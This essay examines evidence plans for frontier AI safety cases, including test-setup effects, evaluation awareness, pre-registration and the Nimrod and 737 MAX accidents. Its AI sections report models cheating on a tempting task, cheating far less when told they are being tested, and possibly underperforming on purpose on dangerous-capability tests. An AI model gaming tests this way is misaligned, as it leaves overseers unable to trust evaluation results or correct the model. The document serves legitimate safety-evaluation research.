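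The designers of the test were also surprised, although they were specialists in this kind of ability. Before the launch, they expected AI to need many more moves than people, even in games it could finish. They had about 500 members of the public play the games and used the median number of moves as the human standard. About six months after the designers made their prediction, Astra, with its reasoning kept, needed fewer moves than that standard on 96% of levels.

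### How much a test result depends on the tester

After training, the developer can replace forecasts with measurements, but two measurements of the same model can differ. The two columns of scores for Astra differ by 37 points in September and 30 in November.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two causes in the standard test software. The software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record grew past 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Both settings were already standard in OpenAI's own products, so the official score understated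 the performance of the setup customers were using.

On the standard set-up, Astra scored lower with low reasoning effort (17.5%) than with none (35.2%). At the same low effort but with its reasoning kept, it scored 98.0%. A tester with a limited budget could have chosen the standard set-up and low effort in good faith and reported that the model was weak.

ARC Prize's simple set-up is good for its purpose, which is to compare companies' models under identical conditions. It is a bad choice for a safety case that relies on an inability argument, because that argument needs the highest score anyone could get from the model. The developer should therefore state in the evidence plan whether it is trying to measure comparative performance or the highest achievable score.

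Tools keep improving after testing ends. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, reports in *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* that its product raised Opus 5's score on that benchmark from 30.16% to 99.95%. The company has an interest in making that claim, but the claim fits the results for Astra. Further training can also add to a model's abilities. METR's *Notes* describe an experiment in which researchers gave four models a small amount of training in following instructions about how to write out their reasoning. On tasks that differed from those in the training, the models' average success rate at following such instructions rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. That is still low, but it is about three times what a tester would have found without the extra training. Gains like these are the reason for the expiry condition in Buhl and colleagues' sketch.

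Test scores can also be too high. METR found that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written fixes that had passed the automatic checks in SWE-bench Verified. An inability argument can still hold when scores are too high, since the error makes the model look more dangerous than it is. But the error undermines an argument that relies on an AI monitor to catch attacks, because the monitor must be as good as its score.

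When a model gets nearly everything right on a test, the score doesn't show how much more the model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test, and 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath. A perfect score rules out an inability argument on that skill, so the developer has to argue that its safeguards are strong enough. For that, it would help to know how far beyond the test the model's abilities go. METR has the same difficulty with AI research skills. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these skills are becoming harder to measure.

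### When the model recognises the test

The results so far assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or might be in a test, makes that assumption doubtful. AISI found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends) in 96% of cases. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening.

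A model can consider that it is being tested without acting on the thought, so Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during its own audits for signs of action. It found that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. Cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader of the safety case cannot correct for the effect.

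Two experiments suggest that the direction varies. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong writer peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. When peralice added one line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous version. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but a safety case that used the 7% figure would badly understate the model's tendency to cheat.

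Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite pattern at OpenAI. All six models handled warnings and restrictions worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved its success rate in opposite directions. So a model that guesses the purpose wrongly may fail in a test where it would have succeeded in real use.

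For tests of dangerous ability, the main worry is that a model might do badly on purpose. When METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system review the model's written reasoning and concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. It also had OpenAI complete a checklist on whether the results could be misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Reviewing the reasoning was sensible, but it relies on the reasoning accurately reflecting how the model reached its answer. If models become harder to monitor, as AISI reports, this check will become less reliable as the need for it grows.

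METR's *Notes* describe a study of 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests in which recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the surroundings looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A model that could do this reliably might show its full ability in the capability tests but behave unusually well in the alignment tests. The alignment results would then mislead the developer about how the model will behave, even though the capability scores were accurate.

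### Which claims to make at which stage

Before training, a developer can best support claims that would hold even if the model turned out stronger than expected. It can argue that a training environment is isolated, that few people can copy the weights, and that a given level of risk is unacceptable. It can forecast the loss closely if it has run its own small experiments, and it may be able to forecast overall ability roughly. It can usually estimate the minimum the model will be able to do, because a larger model trained in a similar way will probably do most of what the last one did.

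The evidence that forecasts can set an upper limit on a model's capabilities is much weaker. The SWE-bench forecast was too high, but the forecasts from METR's task lengths and the trend in OpenAI's loss, along with the ARC designers' expectation, all underestimated progress, which is the more dangerous error for safety. A pretraining safety case that relies on the model being unable to do something is therefore weak, even if the forecaster was careful. It would be safer to assume that the model will cross the next capability threshold and to have the safeguards for it ready before training starts.

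After training, one verified success shows that a model can do something. Showing that it can't is harder, and the claim is reasonable only when the scores are well below the threshold, the testers used the best tools available, and the safety case has an expiry date. Claims about how the model will behave in situations it doesn't identify as tests need evidence from real use, such as the records Hsu and Arnesen compared with their tests. A developer has little such evidence until its own staff have worked with the model for a while.

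A developer can still settle its evidence plan early, but all this affects what the plan should contain. A 2025 plan that named specific test software would have produced a score for Astra that was much too low. A plan that required the best set-up known on the day of the test, including the settings in the company's own products, would have avoided this. Under the rule suggested for the cyber example, testers could also add tests to such a plan at any time, but would need an outside reviewer's approval to drop existing ones.

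## Pre-registration in medicine and psychology: what early commitment changed

Researchers in medicine and psychology have long faced the same problem as the invented cyber company, which could choose its rules after seeing the scores. Researchers testing a heart drug might record deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and cholesterol, for men and for women, at six months and at two years. Even if the drug does nothing, a few of those comparisons will probably look good by chance, and an analyst who has seen them all can write up a good one as if it had been the point of the trial. The analyst could also pick a favourable subgroup or move the cut-off between success and failure. The analyst needn't be dishonest to do this, because some methods seem more sensible than others once people have looked at the data, and they can't easily tell whether the results influenced that judgement.

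The usual remedy is pre-registration, in which researchers lodge their hypotheses, measures and analysis in a dated record before they see the data.

### The arithmetic of a false pass

Let p be the chance that an unsafe model passes a test under one scoring rule. If there are k rules and their errors are independent, the model fails under all of them with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that it passes under at least one is therefore

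1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a developer could defend five ways of scoring a test for harmful behaviour. For example, it might take the average of several attempts or the worst one, and count blank answers as safe or leave them out. If an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing under each rule, a developer that commits to one rule in advance has a 10% risk of a false pass. A developer that tries all five and reports whichever one the model passes has a 41% risk (1 − 0.9^5), assuming the five results are independent.

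That figure assumes independence, which is unrealistic because all five rules score the same answers. If the rules always agreed, trying all of them would leave the risk at 10%. If they all agreed half the time and were independent the other half, the risk would be about 25%. But real analysts have far more than five options. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) lists 29 separate choices open to the analyst in a single study of AI safety tests.

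### Heart trials before and after registration

A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where investigators name their primary outcome, the measure by which they will judge the treatment. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publishing, but none of the earlier ones.

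Registration probably explains part of this drop. In almost half of the later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, so those teams might have reported a success if they could have chosen the outcome afterwards.

But the study compares two periods, so it can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin could discount some other explanations, such as a change in the use of placebo comparisons, which were about as common in both periods. They couldn't discount improvements in ordinary heart care, which left less room for new treatments to help, and they make no claim about cause.

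The type of outcome also changed, but this doesn't account for the drop. Many of the earlier trials looked for an effect on measures such as blood pressure or the state of an artery, which are usually easier to change than the death rate. But among the trials in their tables that judged a treatment by deaths or by events such as strokes, 7 of 14 found a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 did afterwards.

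However, 12 of the later trials received their first funding before the 1997 law, so their teams must have registered partway through. If registration did make the difference, committing before the analysis was enough in many cases, even though the trial had already begun.

### Registered reports in psychology

Some journals go further and offer registered reports. Reviewers assess the question and the methods before the researchers collect data, and the journal agrees to publish whatever they find. In 2013, *Cortex* became the first journal to accept them, according to The Transmitter's *Null and noteworthy*.

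*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compares 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. The gap is large, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of committing to a plan. Authors choose the format, and those with a risky hypothesis may prefer registered reports because they guarantee publication. That guarantee also keeps journals from rejecting papers for dull results.

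Pre-registration without the review and the guarantee seems to do less. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 related studies that had no registered plan, and found no lower share of positive results in the pre-registered group. In sports science, Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026), in *The Uptake of Preregistration*, found that results fully supported the hypothesis in 45% of pre-registered papers and 57% of the others, a difference they call negligible. Here too, researchers chose whether to register, so neither comparison is decisive. But if the pattern is real, a developer that files an evidence plan nobody reads should expect little benefit. To match a registered report, a regulator or board would have to examine the plan and agree beforehand which results will permit release.

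### Plans that researchers did not follow

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each of the 67 trials with its protocol or registry entry. The trial teams had correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and had added 365 outcomes without saying they were new. Goldacre and colleagues counted any openly declared change as correct reporting, and still found discrepancies in 58 trials. They sent the journals a correction letter about each one. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals published none.

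The project had no unregistered trials for comparison, so it can't show how much worse the reporting would have been without registration. Goldacre and colleagues didn't judge whether the changes altered any trial's conclusion, but they cite eight earlier studies that found switching had favoured significant results in half of the trials. The journals had not checked for changes, although checking took only one to seven hours per trial, a short time compared with running one.

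Psychologists have had similar trouble. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined 38 plans behind papers that had earned a pre-registration badge from one journal. They excluded 11 because they couldn't tell which document was the final plan or because it lacked basics such as a sample size or an analysis. Of the other 27 studies, 2 followed the plan and 1 disclosed every departure. The remaining 24 had at least one departure that the paper did not fully disclose, most often in the exclusion criteria or the statistical analysis. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* examined 459 pre-registrations and found that more than half of the studies left out a planned hypothesis and more than half added a new one.

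These audits count departures from plans, and a departure may be trivial or even an improvement. In one of the studies that Claesen and colleagues checked, the researchers had planned to test 80 children and tested 81 by mistake. The audits do show that publishing a plan doesn't ensure that researchers follow it. Somebody still has to compare the plan with the results, and the plan has to be specific enough for the comparison to work.

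### Changing the plan openly

Researchers who pre-register a plan can still change it, as long as they date the change and explain it. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* lists good reasons to do so, including unforeseen events, mistakes and assumptions that prove false. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a strict form of pre-registration. Before collecting any data, the team put its prompts, pass criteria and scoring scripts into a version-control system, which records every edit. If the team later finds a flaw in a criterion, it leaves the original file unchanged so that readers can see which rules applied to which experiment.

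Researchers can also report findings they didn't plan to look for, as long as they label them exploratory. Readers then treat these findings as hypotheses to test in the next study.

Stopping rules address a different temptation, to keep checking the data and stop when the results look good. Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of looking effective at any single check. If the team checks five times at equal intervals as the data build up, the chance of at least one false success is about 14%. It would be 23% if the checks were independent, but each one includes all the earlier data. Trial designers compensate by requiring much stronger evidence at the early checks.

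Large trials usually leave those checks to an independent data monitoring board. Its members see the results for each group while the investigators stay blind, and they can recommend stopping if the treatment is clearly working or clearly doing harm. A trial that stops early may miss other benefits. Kaplan and Irvin's list includes PREVENT, a trial on recurrent blood clots that ended early because the treatment worked. They note that it might also have shown a reduction in deaths if it had run its full course.

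An AI developer could copy this arrangement. Outsiders would watch the scores for dangerous abilities during training and could call for a pause, while the people who could amend the evidence plan would not see the scores. This would be awkward, because staff use test scores to steer training.

### Pre-registered tests of AI

Gringras calls pre-registration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, but a few teams have tried it. The most ambitious attempt is a trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the steps of making a virus, using one that doesn't cause disease. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. They registered the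 trial before it started and a detailed analysis plan before unblinding, when they learned who had been in which group, but they still had to make several changes.

| Part of the plan | Original | Changed to | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting accuracy needed to move on | Errors of at most 5% | Errors of at most 10% | Day 2 |
| DNA yield in the cloning task | 5 micrograms | 1 microgram | Before the first sample |
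| Virus yield that counts as success | Original level | One fifth of that level | After the study, before unblinding |
| Main statistical test | An approximation for large numbers | An exact test for small numbers | Before unblinding |

The analysts lowered the success threshold after the study had ended, which looks bad, but they didn't yet know who had used AI, so they couldn't have chosen the new level to favour either group. They also disclosed the change and gave a reason. The treatment changed too, because participants received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when those models came out in the last weeks of the trial.

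Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The trial could easily have missed a real effect, even though this result looks reassuring for safety, because the team had planned for completion rates of about 40% and 19% and so few people succeeded. The 95% range for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have more than doubled a novice's chances. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in an analysis they label post hoc, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, again with a wide range.

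Pre-registration makes it harder for a drug company to find the effect it hopes for by luck. An AI developer testing for danger, however, hopes to find no effect, and it can get that result without breaking any rule by running a trial that is too small or too hard. Its plan therefore has to state how large an effect the trial must rule out. If Hong and colleagues had needed to rule out a doubling, their result would have been inconclusive.

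The choice of task can matter even more. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, some with AI models from the same period and some without. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. A developer free to pick its type of test after seeing both studies could cite only the laboratory trial.

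Gringras's own study tested six models on four safety benchmarks, comparing direct answers with answers produced through software that, for example, splits a question into parts. The paper lists nine departures from the registered plan, and in four of them Gringras had gone back to the registered method. The others include an extra model, a different statistical method and a wrongly set limit on the length of answers. The plan itself contained a worse mistake. The questions registered as a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, tested knowledge of facts about AI instead, so following the plan exactly would have measured the wrong thing. Gringras added proper questions in an addendum and kept the old ones as a control.

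The study also shows how much results can depend on scoring. Detecting refusals with a simple keyword check, instead of the AI judge Gringras used, would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. *IatroBench* (2026), a pre-registered test of whether models leave out important medical information, provides a smaller example. The plan excluded empty answers, but the published analysis gave GPT-5.2's empty answers the worst possible score. Under the planned rule, the result for that model is no longer statistically significant. The paper discloses this in a table of deviations, so readers can decide how to treat the empty answers.

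Some reporting standards now ask for this sort of commitment. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) says that a company's report on a model should state which results would have changed its conclusion. To earn full credit, the report must also say whether the company registered that interpretation in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. Because AI experiments are so easy to repeat, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) adds a requirement that researchers disclose how many prompts they tried before settling on the registered one. A developer's evidence plan could require a similar disclosure, since a plan written after fifteen trial runs is not really an early one.

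### Where the comparison with a drug trial fails

Researchers register a drug trial when the drug already exists, so the medical evidence supports fixing a plan before testing but has little bearing on fixing it before training. The argument for committing earlier is that developers test their models throughout training, so staff may have a good idea of the scores by the time of the formal evaluation. Committing before the model exists is at least feasible. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a protocol registered in March 2026 for models that four companies had yet to release. The protocol specified which types of model would qualify, and the researchers later ran it on six of them, treating only the first as a confirmatory test and the rest as exploratory. Unlike a developer, however, they could not change the models they were testing.

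A developer whose model fails a safety test can train it a little more and run the test again, whereas a drug company that changes a failed molecule has a different drug and needs new trials. Often the developer should retrain and retest, since finding and fixing faults is a large part of the reason for testing. But suppose it has committed to one scoring rule, under which an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing. If it follows its plan throughout but retrains the model four times, and every version is still unsafe, the chance that at least one of the five versions passes is 41%, again assuming independence.

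Retraining can also teach a model to handle questions like those in the test without changing how it behaves elsewhere, which raises the risk further. The builder of a nuclear plant may likewise repair a part that fails the acceptance criteria in the plant's licence, but an inspector can examine the repaired part. Nobody can yet check a retrained model so directly. An evidence plan for a model therefore needs rules that a drug trial can do without. The plan should limit the number of retries, hold back some test questions for the final version, and require the developer to report every failed version along with the one that passed.

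## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case written after decades of service

Researchers who pre-register a study commit themselves before they have a result to defend. Work on the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod patrol aircraft, by contrast, began after the type had been flying for more than thirty years, when many of the people involved already took its safety for granted.

The Nimrod's safety case was only 18 months old on 2 September 2006, when one of the aircraft, XV230, refuelled in mid-air during a mission over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes later, its crew received warnings of a fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. They sent a mayday and turned towards Kandahar, but the aircraft exploded in the air, killing all 14 people on board, as Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* recounts.

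The Defence Secretary appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister known for aviation cases, to investigate the wider causes. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that the safety case had been the best opportunity to prevent the accident.

### The fuel and the hot duct

The Nimrod had a duct that carried hot air from one engine to another so the crew could shut engines down and restart them in flight. According to the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE), the duct ran through the bottom of a bay, close to fuel pipes. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, said that the hot-air pipes were at 400 degrees and that the bay had no fire suppression system.

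The manufacturers created the danger in three steps, according to the executive summary of Haddon-Cave's review, reprinted as Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969. British Aerospace added a cooling pack with its own hot duct in about 1979, and permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the ducting ignited the fire. He thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, with a leaking coupling as the next most likely source. Investigators cut short their search of the crash site because enemy forces were nearby, and most of the wreckage later disappeared.

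FlightGlobal reported that the fire threat from the Nimrod's frequent fuel leaks had come to light in the mid-1980s, and that people had since underestimated or forgotten it.

### Who wrote the safety case and who accepted it

Work on the safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002, partway through the work. Haddon-Cave criticised all three organisations that took part.

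| Organisation | Role | What Haddon-Cave found |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems, the manufacturer | Wrote the first two phases | Rushed the work, left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and hid the scale of this from its customer |
| The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team | Accepted BAE's work and carried out the third phase | Put a relatively junior person in charge and failed to read BAE's reports carefully |
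| QinetiQ, a defence technology company | Independent adviser | Sent a poorly briefed person to the key meeting and signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports |

The two percentages overlap, because a hazard could be both open (unresolved) and unclassified (without a risk rating). The fire hazard from the hot duct, which BAE numbered H73, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had completed the task properly. Haddon-Cave later recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session.

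The project team then had to rate the outstanding hazards itself, and it rated H73 as "Tolerable". In November 2004, before the work ended, a hot duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

A rule against accepting a safety case while a potentially catastrophic hazard remains open would have stopped the handover in 2004. But the team could still have satisfied the rule later by giving H73 the wrong rating, as it did, so someone independent would also have had to check the reasons for each rating.

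### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. He thought this had turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise. Someone who assumes the aircraft is safe treats an open hazard as unfinished paperwork and sees little reason to inspect the pipes.

The commercial arrangement encouraged the same attitude, because the ministry was paying BAE for a completed safety case and BAE wanted its customer to accept the work. Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases in general tended to give the answer the customer or designer wanted, and that contractors often padded them to justify their invoices. He also found that BAE had deliberately kept quiet about the number of open hazards, which bias alone does not explain.

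Thirty years of flying was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose a fleet has flown 300,000 hours without a catastrophic fire (an invented figure). By the formula used earlier for the engine controller, this rules out only a rate higher than about one fire in 100,000 hours, with 95% confidence. This limit holds only if the aircraft and its use have stayed the same. The Nimrod got its permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989, and the RAF used it much more heavily from the late 1990s, in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Its flights in the 1970s were therefore almost no evidence of how dangerous an overflow during refuelling would be.

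### How much the late start explains

Haddon-Cave believed that even a safety case written that late would have identified the fire hazard and prevented the loss, if it had been prepared with proper skill and care. He was judging with hindsight, but fuel pipes beside a very hot duct are a fairly obvious hazard. The accident is therefore weaker evidence for starting the safety case early than it first appears.

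Many of the failings could have ruined an early safety case too. BAE was assessing design flaws that it or its predecessors had introduced, and its independent adviser did not read the results. None of the crews or engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, helped write the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

The ministry was also short of money and attention. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of Haddon-Cave's review, describes a target of cutting the defence logistics organisation's costs by 20% in about five years. The project team's leader said he felt "abandoned" after the ministry removed a senior tier above him. In 1998 an airworthiness review team warned that the Nimrod force was overstretched, but a meeting on its report dismissed the concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

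Nor had anyone monitored trends in the fuel leaks or analysed the history of duct failures. The great advantage of writing the safety case as late as 2001 should have been the operating record, three decades of leaks and repairs that the designers in 1969 did not have.

The late start did harm in two other ways. By then the aircraft had a long flying record, which reassured people, and any fault was expensive to fix, as at Sellafield. By 2001 the RAF would have had to modify or ground aircraft that it needed for operations and had planned to retire in 2006. Haddon-Cave cites Kelly's warning about the "apologetic safety case", in which writers avoid uncomfortable truths about a finished system because nobody can afford to redesign it.

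Yet a safety case written in 1969 would not have been enough either. Its writers might have caught the problem with the original duct, but they could not have assessed the cooling pack added in 1979 or the refuelling equipment added in 1989, which probably supplied the fuel. They would have had to reopen the case at each modification, as a phased safety case requires.

Haddon-Cave also agreed with Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid that it is counter-productive to reconstruct the safety case that engineers should have written during development decades earlier. They wanted people writing a safety case for an old system to identify the hazards, check whether the existing controls work and decide what to repair first. That is more useful than collecting old design documents, and it leaves less room for assuming that the system is safe.

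### The risk case

Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted the ministry to keep them but rename them "risk cases", to draw attention to managing risk instead of assuming safety. He defined a risk case as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP", meaning as low as reasonably practicable. Each type of aircraft would have a single, concise risk case covering its whole life. The regulator and the armed services would write it themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.

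Haddon-Cave's most convincing proposal was to involve crews and mechanics, who knew the aircraft best and had the most to lose. Renaming the safety case a "risk case" would probably have achieved less. The definition still requires confirmation, and a tired project team could have rated H73 as tolerable in a risk case too. Haddon-Cave also wanted the regulator to own the risk case, which would have removed the problem of outsourcing but left the regulator judging its own document.

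The ministry adopted institutional reforms but not the new name, "risk case". UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) records that in December 2009 the Defence Secretary told the House of Commons about plans for a military aviation authority and changes to airworthiness management. The authority began work in April 2010 and issued its regulations in August 2011. The ministry considered risk cases but rejected them, according to Feakins and colleagues. Ministry of Defence guidance still uses the term "safety case", and includes a section on what to do if the conclusion is that the system is not safe enough.

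Clymer and colleagues briefly suggest reviewing risk cases alongside safety cases for AI. Feakins and colleagues cite this history to object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases. That is true of Haddon-Cave's proposal, but it doesn't show that using both is a bad idea. If a separate team had written the strongest argument that the Nimrod was dangerous, the reviewers would have had a reason to ask about H73.

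### Leveson's objection and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the method itself is partly to blame. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she writes that people asked to argue that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Greenblatt's objection to safety cases for AI is similar. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes how closely Leveson's criticisms match Haddon-Cave's. She has also suggested that the bias spreads to regulators, who adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence when they should be opposing them.

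Defenders of safety cases concede part of this. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern, though they deny that developers write safety cases only at the end of development. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson, a former British offshore regulator, also accepts this concern and argues that the remedy is a well-qualified regulator who rigorously challenges the document. He considers the Nimrod safety case a seriously flawed version of the method, so its failure is weak evidence about offshore safety cases that face such a challenge.

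Leveson (2014) wrote in *The Next Accident Awaits*, an email discussion among safety engineers, that review "will not solve the problem when our analysis methods are inadequate". Regulators increasingly set goals and leave companies to show that they have met them, and she worries that engineers lack the techniques to tell whether they have. Wilkinson has the better argument on the Nimrod, because nobody needed a new method to notice H73, and a reviewer who read the reports could have asked about it. Leveson's point is stronger for frontier AI, where even a diligent reviewer lacks a reliable way to establish what a model cannot do.

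Other engineers doubted that safety cases are especially prone to bias. One contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, from the same mailing list, knew companies that presented the same evidence for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to safety-case assessors, and he saw no systematic difference in how the two groups judged it. White (2014), who had written several safety cases, agreed in the same discussion that an author sets out to argue that a system is safe, but said that the author can claim only what the evidence supports. A conscientious author works this way, but the Nimrod team claimed without adequate evidence that H73 was tolerable, and the adviser who should have objected had not read the reports.

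### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

Nobody has established whether safety cases reduce or increase accidents. Leveson wrote that some industries using them, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replied that she gave no source for this and that published North Sea data do not support it. But the British figures he cites start in the late 1990s, several years after offshore safety cases became compulsory, so they cannot show what difference the requirement made.

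The best study Wilkinson cites is a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra. It found good support for the view that safety cases had improved the identification and control of hazards offshore. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before writing one. Opinions on safety culture were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. Vectra reviewed perceived benefits, which are weaker evidence than a fall in accidents. Wilkinson also has a stake in the answer, because Wilkinson helped to develop the offshore regime in Britain and then the regulator in Australia.

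Accident counts may never show whether safety cases prevent major accidents, because such accidents are so rare. Suppose an industry averages one disaster every 20 years, adopts safety cases and then goes 20 years without a disaster. Even if the underlying rate had not changed, the chance of this happening would be e^(−1), or about 37%. The chance would fall to 5% only after about 60 years without a disaster, and by then much else about the industry would have changed. Minor injuries are more common, but Wilkinson notes that they don't track the risk of a major accident.

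Habli and colleagues point out that the same question remains unanswered for most other safety activities. Researchers could learn more from experiments, for example by planting known faults in safety cases and in ordinary compliance files and counting how many the reviewers find, but they have seldom done so. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found that people who propose methods for calculating how much confidence a safety argument deserves usually support them with an example that gives a plausible result, instead of a controlled experiment or a historical study.

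## The Boeing 737 MAX: an early safety assessment that the design outgrew

The Nimrod's safety case came decades after the aircraft. Boeing rated the danger of new flight-control software for the 737 MAX airliner early in the design, but kept that rating after giving the software far more power over the aircraft. Two 737 MAXs crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. US aircraft certification requires a system safety assessment instead of a safety case. In it, the manufacturer lists possible failures, rates their severity and explains why the design is acceptable.

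### What the software did, and how Boeing rated it

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tend to push an already high nose further up. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowers the nose by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acted when a sensor showed a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

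Engineers sort failures into four classes: minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. By convention, a major failure may happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one once in ten million and a catastrophic one once in a billion. No single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, so the class determines how much protection the designers must build in. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", a rating that did not require a second sensor.

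The rating depended on assumptions about pilots, which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, sets out in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing assumed that pilots would readily notice the problem and could counter it without unusual skill or strength. It expected them to turn the stabiliser back immediately with the trim switches, and to follow a memorised procedure if the movement continued. Boeing also assumed that they would respond within four seconds, and Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* describes this assumption as one reason for the "major" rating.

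Boeing rated the failure "hazardous" if it happened during a steep, tightening turn, which airliners rarely make. It then assumed a one in a thousand chance that the aircraft would be in such extreme conditions, so the failure itself could happen once in 10,000 hours and still meet the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³). A panel from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine foreign regulators questioned this calculation in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), because it believed the one in a thousand figure was meant for choosing flight tests.

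### The redesign of March 2016

Test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing's managers approved a more powerful MCAS to fix this, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

| | Early version | Certified version |
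|---|---|---|
| Largest stabiliser movement per activation | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| Speeds at which it worked | High only | High and low |
| Trigger | High angle of attack and high g-force | High angle of attack alone |
| Time to reach the largest movement, at 0.27 degrees per second | 2.2 seconds | 9.3 seconds |

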